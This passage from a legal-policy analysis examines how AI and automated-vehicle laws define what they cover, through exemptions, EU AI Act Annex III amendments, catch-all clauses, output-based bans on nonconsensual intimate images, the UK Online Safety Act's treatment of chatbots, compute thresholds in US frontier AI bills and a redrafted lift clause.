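Exemptions also affect competitors differently. Any maker can petition for one, so Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) overstates the Zoox decision by presenting it as an official choice of leader. But a small company would struggle to produce a petition like Zoox's, whose appendices ran to the letter U and included an owner's manual, training for first responders and a guide for emergencies. NHTSA has acknowledged that the process, which it designed for conventional vehicles, is too slow for automated ones.

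For trucks, the unequal treatment affects workers. Setting out warning triangles means walking along a highway, so if a beacon warns traffic as well as a triangle does, human drivers should be allowed to use one too. Aurora suggested extending the relief to ordinary trucks, and FMCSA agreed in 2024 that the idea had promise but said it had no data on trucks with human drivers. The exemption does not cover ordinary trucks, so their drivers must still get out and walk along the shoulder to place triangles.

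The evidence is thin partly because the legal test requires only that equal safety be "likely". This matters more as the number of trucks grows. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in the spring of 2026 and told FMCSA that its fleet could reach thousands within five years. Congress capped NHTSA's exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year but set no limit for FMCSA, so an exemption based on evidence from ten hours of flashing lights and two small studies could become the normal rule for a whole class of truck.

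The other weakness is how much depends on the officials in charge. FMCSA rejected the beacons in December 2024 and allowed them ten months later, before Aurora had any record of using them in regular driverless service. Tighter terms explain some of the change, but a different administration's enthusiasm for driverless trucks probably explains more. Officials could use the same discretion to reverse the decision. Zoox is exposed too, because NHTSA can narrow or suspend its authorization at will. The public commented on the petition in the spring but may have no say in later changes to where the taxis run.

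### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA intends to make exemptions like Zoox's largely unnecessary. According to Baker Donelson, the agency plans to modify most of the provisions that the exemption sets aside so that driverless vehicles can comply with them. The proposals on wipers, defrosters and brakes are part of this work. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the October proposal on cyan lights would also drop requirements for manual controls that an automated vehicle doesn't need.

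New equipment standards would address the misfit better than a series of exemptions. Every maker would face the same rule, and the cap of 2,500 would no longer matter. But the conditions attached to the exemptions would also end. Suppose NHTSA finishes the standards by July 2028, when Zoox's exemption expires, and the tests of driving ability are still years away. Unless NHTSA had already put the conditions into a general rule, Zoox could then build a taxi that meets every standard and sell rides in it with no federal duty to keep remote assistants on call or report lane departures each month. It would be in the position Waymo is in now, and NHTSA would supervise it less closely than in 2026.

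FMCSA is working on rules for driverless trucks. It mentioned the project when it refused to allow the beacons in 2024, and *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* (Wolfe, 2026) still listed rules on autonomous trucks among those to watch in July 2026. According to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026), the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy repeated the plan and included another for freight corridors that cross state lines.

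Congress could separate supervision from exemptions. The BUILD 250 Act, a draft transport bill that a House committee released on 18 May 2026, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles, with evidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The developer would have to describe how the system detects pedestrians and what it does when it reaches the limits of its operating area. The duty would apply even to a truck that meets every equipment rule and so needs no exemption. Baker Donelson's lawyers think the efforts in Congress have stalled for now.

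## Powers and drafting methods that widen coverage

Exemptions can't bring the smart lock, the hospital's generator controller or the chatbot that gives pension advice under a rule. Extending a rule to them requires either a power the legislature has already granted or new legislation.

### Adding a use to Annex III

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add or change uses in Annex III by delegated act. The systems must be intended by their makers for one of the annex's existing areas, and must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of systems already listed.

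The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria when it compares the risks. Several concern the harm, including its possible severity, how many people it could affect, whether it has already happened and how easily someone could reverse it. Others concern whether the people exposed can opt out and how much power they have against whoever uses the system. The Commission also looks at the system's purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes and how far it acts alone. The benefits of a use and the protection that other EU law already gives can count against adding it.

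The hospital's generator controller would probably qualify. "Critical infrastructure" is an existing area, patients can't opt out of a power cut, and a death is irreversible. The main argument against adding it is that other rules already make hospitals prepare for power cuts. Car insurance pricing is more doubtful. It fits the area of essential services, but the legislature chose to name only life and health insurance. The EU treaties don't let a delegated act change a law's essential elements, and an insurer could argue that this choice was one of them.

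Article 7 can't help with the smart lock, because it covers only Annex III and the lock's gap comes from the rules on products. It doesn't help much with the pension chatbot, since the maker of a general assistant doesn't intend it for any particular area. Adding a new area takes an ordinary law. Starting in 2028, the Commission must report periodically on whether to add one.

The Commission appears not to have used its Article 7 power so far. It has little reason to hurry, because the duties for Annex III systems don't start until December 2027 and its guidelines on the existing entries are still in draft. The July amendments did not change Article 7.

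The Commission can use this power to cover a system that lies outside a borrowed category, or to rewrite an entry whose threshold is too high. It can't use the power to add AI requirements to sector law or to adapt a rule that assumes a human operator. The main drawback is delay, since Parliament and the Council have up to six months to object after the Commission has gathered its evidence and drafted the act.

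### Catch-all clauses

A catch-all clause has no fixed list of areas, so it could in principle cover anything outside the older category or below its threshold. Some catch-alls have no effect until a regulator acts, as with the last item on South Korea's list, which the ministry has left empty. Even a regulator keener on new rules might hesitate to name an area, because doing so creates a decision that others can challenge. It would have to defend the choice to the firms that will bear the duties, and then supervise them with the staff it has.

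Other catch-alls take effect at once, and courts decide what they cover. American courts often read them narrowly. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 excludes the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), a man who worked for an electronics retailer argued that these words covered him. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they covered only transport workers because they followed a list of seamen and railroad employees. If an AI law listed lifts, cranes and "any other system of comparable risk", a court might apply it to the stair-climbing robot but not to a chatbot, however dangerous the chatbot's advice.

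A court can also strike down a catch-all for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, after trying several times to give the clause a stable meaning. The case concerned criminal punishment, where the vagueness standard is strictest, but a firm facing large fines would probably cite it.

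### Banning an output instead of a purpose

Some harms need a separate rule. In early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok is a general-purpose tool, and none of the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act covers a program that makes pictures. The Act's list of prohibited practices didn't mention such images, and the Commission has no power to add to that list by delegated act.

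The legislature therefore added two prohibitions through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. For a firm that puts a system on the market, either prohibition applies in two situations:

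1. Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A purpose test alone would have covered "nudification" apps that advertise what they do but missed a general image editor, whose maker can truthfully say it intended the tool for holiday photos and advertisements. The same problem arises with health chatbots, but there the maker's description isn't decisive. If ordinary users can repeatedly get the forbidden result, the maker has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

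The preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Developers may still build models with the technical ability to produce such images. A firm that offers its model through a website may also have to follow up and report misuse, which a firm that has released its model for download can't do to the same extent.

The prohibition is narrower for users, applying only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. It does not cover someone who gets an explicit image by accident, or someone who uses a poorly protected editor to remove a lamp post from a photo.

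The new test is less precise than a list of products. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the European Union legislature wrote in the preamble that measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 would still let through 10,000 images in a million attempts, so the firm would cite the preamble and the regulator the article. Open models raise another dispute, because someone can often remove a downloaded model's refusals with modest further training, and the regulation doesn't define when a modification is "significant".

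Even this rule borrows its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 directive, and it excuses conduct that has a "without right" defence under national law. The preamble mentions testers who try to make a model produce such material to check its safeguards. Because the defence depends on national law, their legal position may depend on the country where they work.

There is some overlap with criminal law, so the preamble includes a reminder to member states not to punish the same conduct twice. The legislature limited overreach by excluding cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, medical uses and edits that expose no more than the original.

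A ban defined by output uses neither categories nor thresholds, so it can close the gaps they create. But it works here mainly because nobody wants the output. A similar ban on medical advice from chatbots would block good advice along with bad.

### Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act

Britain responded to the same images with an older statute, the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act places its main duties on user-to-user services, where one person can encounter content that another has posted, and on search services, which search more than one website or database. Separate rules require age checks on services that provide pornography. Legislators were mostly thinking of social networks and search engines.

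Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explained in an open letter in November 2024 how these categories apply to generative AI. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output, or chatbots they have built, with other users on the service. It also covers a chatbot that searches several websites to answer a question, and one that can generate pornography. Ofcom confirmed in December 2025 that the Act does not cover a chatbot with none of these features. A companion app that talks privately with a teenager, using only what its model has learned, may therefore have no duties under the Act.

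Grok could make the same image on X and in its standalone app, but the Online Safety Act treated the two differently. Ofcom could open an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 because X is a user-to-user service, but it said that the way the Act deals with chatbots left it unable to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app.

In February the government promised to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers, using the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. Its amendment relied on a power for ministers to change the 2023 Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Unlike California's law, it did not define "chatbot". Because the power is based on content, the regulations can also cover an image generator or a voice assistant, which few people would call a chatbot. But a provider can't tell from the power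 itself whether or when it will have duties, and ministers can amend an Act with much less scrutiny than a bill receives.

Even when the Act covers chatbots, some of its duties fit them poorly. For example, services must take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, but in a private conversation the user has usually read the answer by then and there is nothing to take down. The duties to assess and reduce risks in advance fit better.

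Amending the older law can close any of the four kinds of gap. A legislature can widen the category, lower the threshold, write AI requirements into a sector's rules, or name who takes over a human's duties, as the UK did for cars. But it has to amend each statute separately. Amending a definition also changes every other law that borrows it by dynamic reference, and the drafters may not know which laws those are.

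### Scope by compute and company size

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly define their scope by the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, and often by the size of its developer, rather than by sector. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws can cover a general-purpose model not named in any product law, and a developer can calculate in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

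But a numeric threshold creates its own gap, and lobbying can change it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists changes that the sponsors of California's law made to address opponents' concerns. The sponsors raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer.

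A threshold set too low covers too many firms. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, written by the AI company Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His point has some force, since a fixed threshold covers more firms as computing gets cheaper.

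Training methods also improve, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three. A rule with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would then miss models as dangerous as those it was written for. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. It deals with falling compute needs by letting the Commission raise or lower that threshold and designate models below it.

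American bills have delegated less of that power. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but the change would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. Only the FRONTIER Act has a scope definition that one can take apart in detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and the text appears as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It then sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years, counting affiliates:

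- A frontier developer has trained such a model, or started to. It has no minimum size.
- A large one also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The lowest tier has no revenue test because the test in an earlier draft left a gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws used revenue only to identify large developers. A laboratory with billions in investment but no product would have had no duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under the July text, such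 a laboratory has transparency and incident-reporting duties once it crosses the compute threshold.

The July text closes only part of the loophole, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spends $10 billion and sells nothing does not count as "large", so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor.

The bill lets its regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must set each threshold where it best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking better algorithms into account. But if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, only Congress can lower the threshold to cover them.

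The count includes the original training run and any later training of an existing model. A startup that downloads a model already above the threshold and adjusts it slightly could arguably have trained a frontier model, although Congress is unlikely to have such a startup in mind. The bill also borrows its definition of "artificial intelligence" by citing a section of a 2020 statute, so an American court would presume that the reference is static.

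These details may change. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and said the full text would follow.

The other two bills are newer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the "most advanced" AI development. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes its subject as "frontier models" and names no compute threshold or company size. The table draws mainly on Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and on the July text for the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

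| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | "Advanced" models | "Frontier" models |
| How the bill controls them | Duties that grow with the developer's size, and no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |
| Who checks | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

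The bills also differ in which uses of a model they control. A release licence does not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research, but the SAFE AI Act's tests would. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed only when outsiders get access, but it also requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover the decision to use a model internally.

An imprecise definition matters more as the duties get heavier. A developer that wrongly thinks it is outside the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has failed to file reports, but under a licensing law the same mistake would make its product launch illegal. Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act would adapt as the technology changes, which suggests that the regulator may get more room to define what the Act covers. That would avoid the FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds, but firms would be less certain whether they were covered. Any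 gap would also last a while, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Compute and size rules can cover general-purpose models that fit no older category. They miss a toy, a hiring tool or a small program that doses chlorine, however much harm it could do, because none of these needs anything near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rules may in time become borrowed definitions too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI to base a federal law on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states. Such a law would start with the thresholds the states had negotiated.

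### The lift clause, redrafted

The invented clause about lifts made an AI system high-risk if it controlled a lift, as the Lifts Act 1995 defines one, that required inspection. A drafter could combine several of these methods to replace it:

An AI law could treat a system as high-risk if it controls or monitors a machine that carries people from one level to another, and its failure could seriously injure them. The law could add that a system controlling a lift that requires inspection under the Lifts Act 1995, as amended, always meets this test. It could let the minister excuse a class of systems from a duty only if another law in force imposes an equivalent duty. Where the Lifts Act gives a duty to an attendant and an AI system does the attendant's work, the AI law could require the system's maker to ensure that the system performs that duty.

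Paragraph 1 covers the stair-climbing robot, the home lift that rises less than three metres and the software that only monitors the cable for wear. Paragraph 2 keeps the old definition for ordinary lifts, so their coverage stays certain. If Parliament later raises the inspection threshold, the lifts below it lose their automatic coverage but can still qualify under paragraph 1. Paragraph 3 keeps lifts in mines under the AI law until the mining regulator has written equivalent rules. Paragraph 4 gives a company the duty that the missing attendant would have had.

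The new clause is harder to apply. The maker of a home lift could once measure its height to know whether it was covered, but now has to judge whether a fault "could seriously injure" someone, and may pay for advice on a product that turns out not to be covered. Lift inspectors would be responsible for robots they are not trained to inspect, and they may have no legal power to enter a hospital to examine them. Paragraph 4 requires the software to check the doors but sets no standard for how well it must do so, which the 1995 Act could leave to an attendant's common sense.

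Paragraph 1 also covers too much, because helicopters and cable cars carry people from one level to another. Ministers could exempt them under paragraph 3 if the laws that already govern them had equivalent AI rules, but aviation law mostly doesn't yet. To keep helicopters out of a clause about lifts, the legislature would have to exclude them, and the quickest way to write the exclusion would be to borrow the definition of "aircraft" from an aviation statute.
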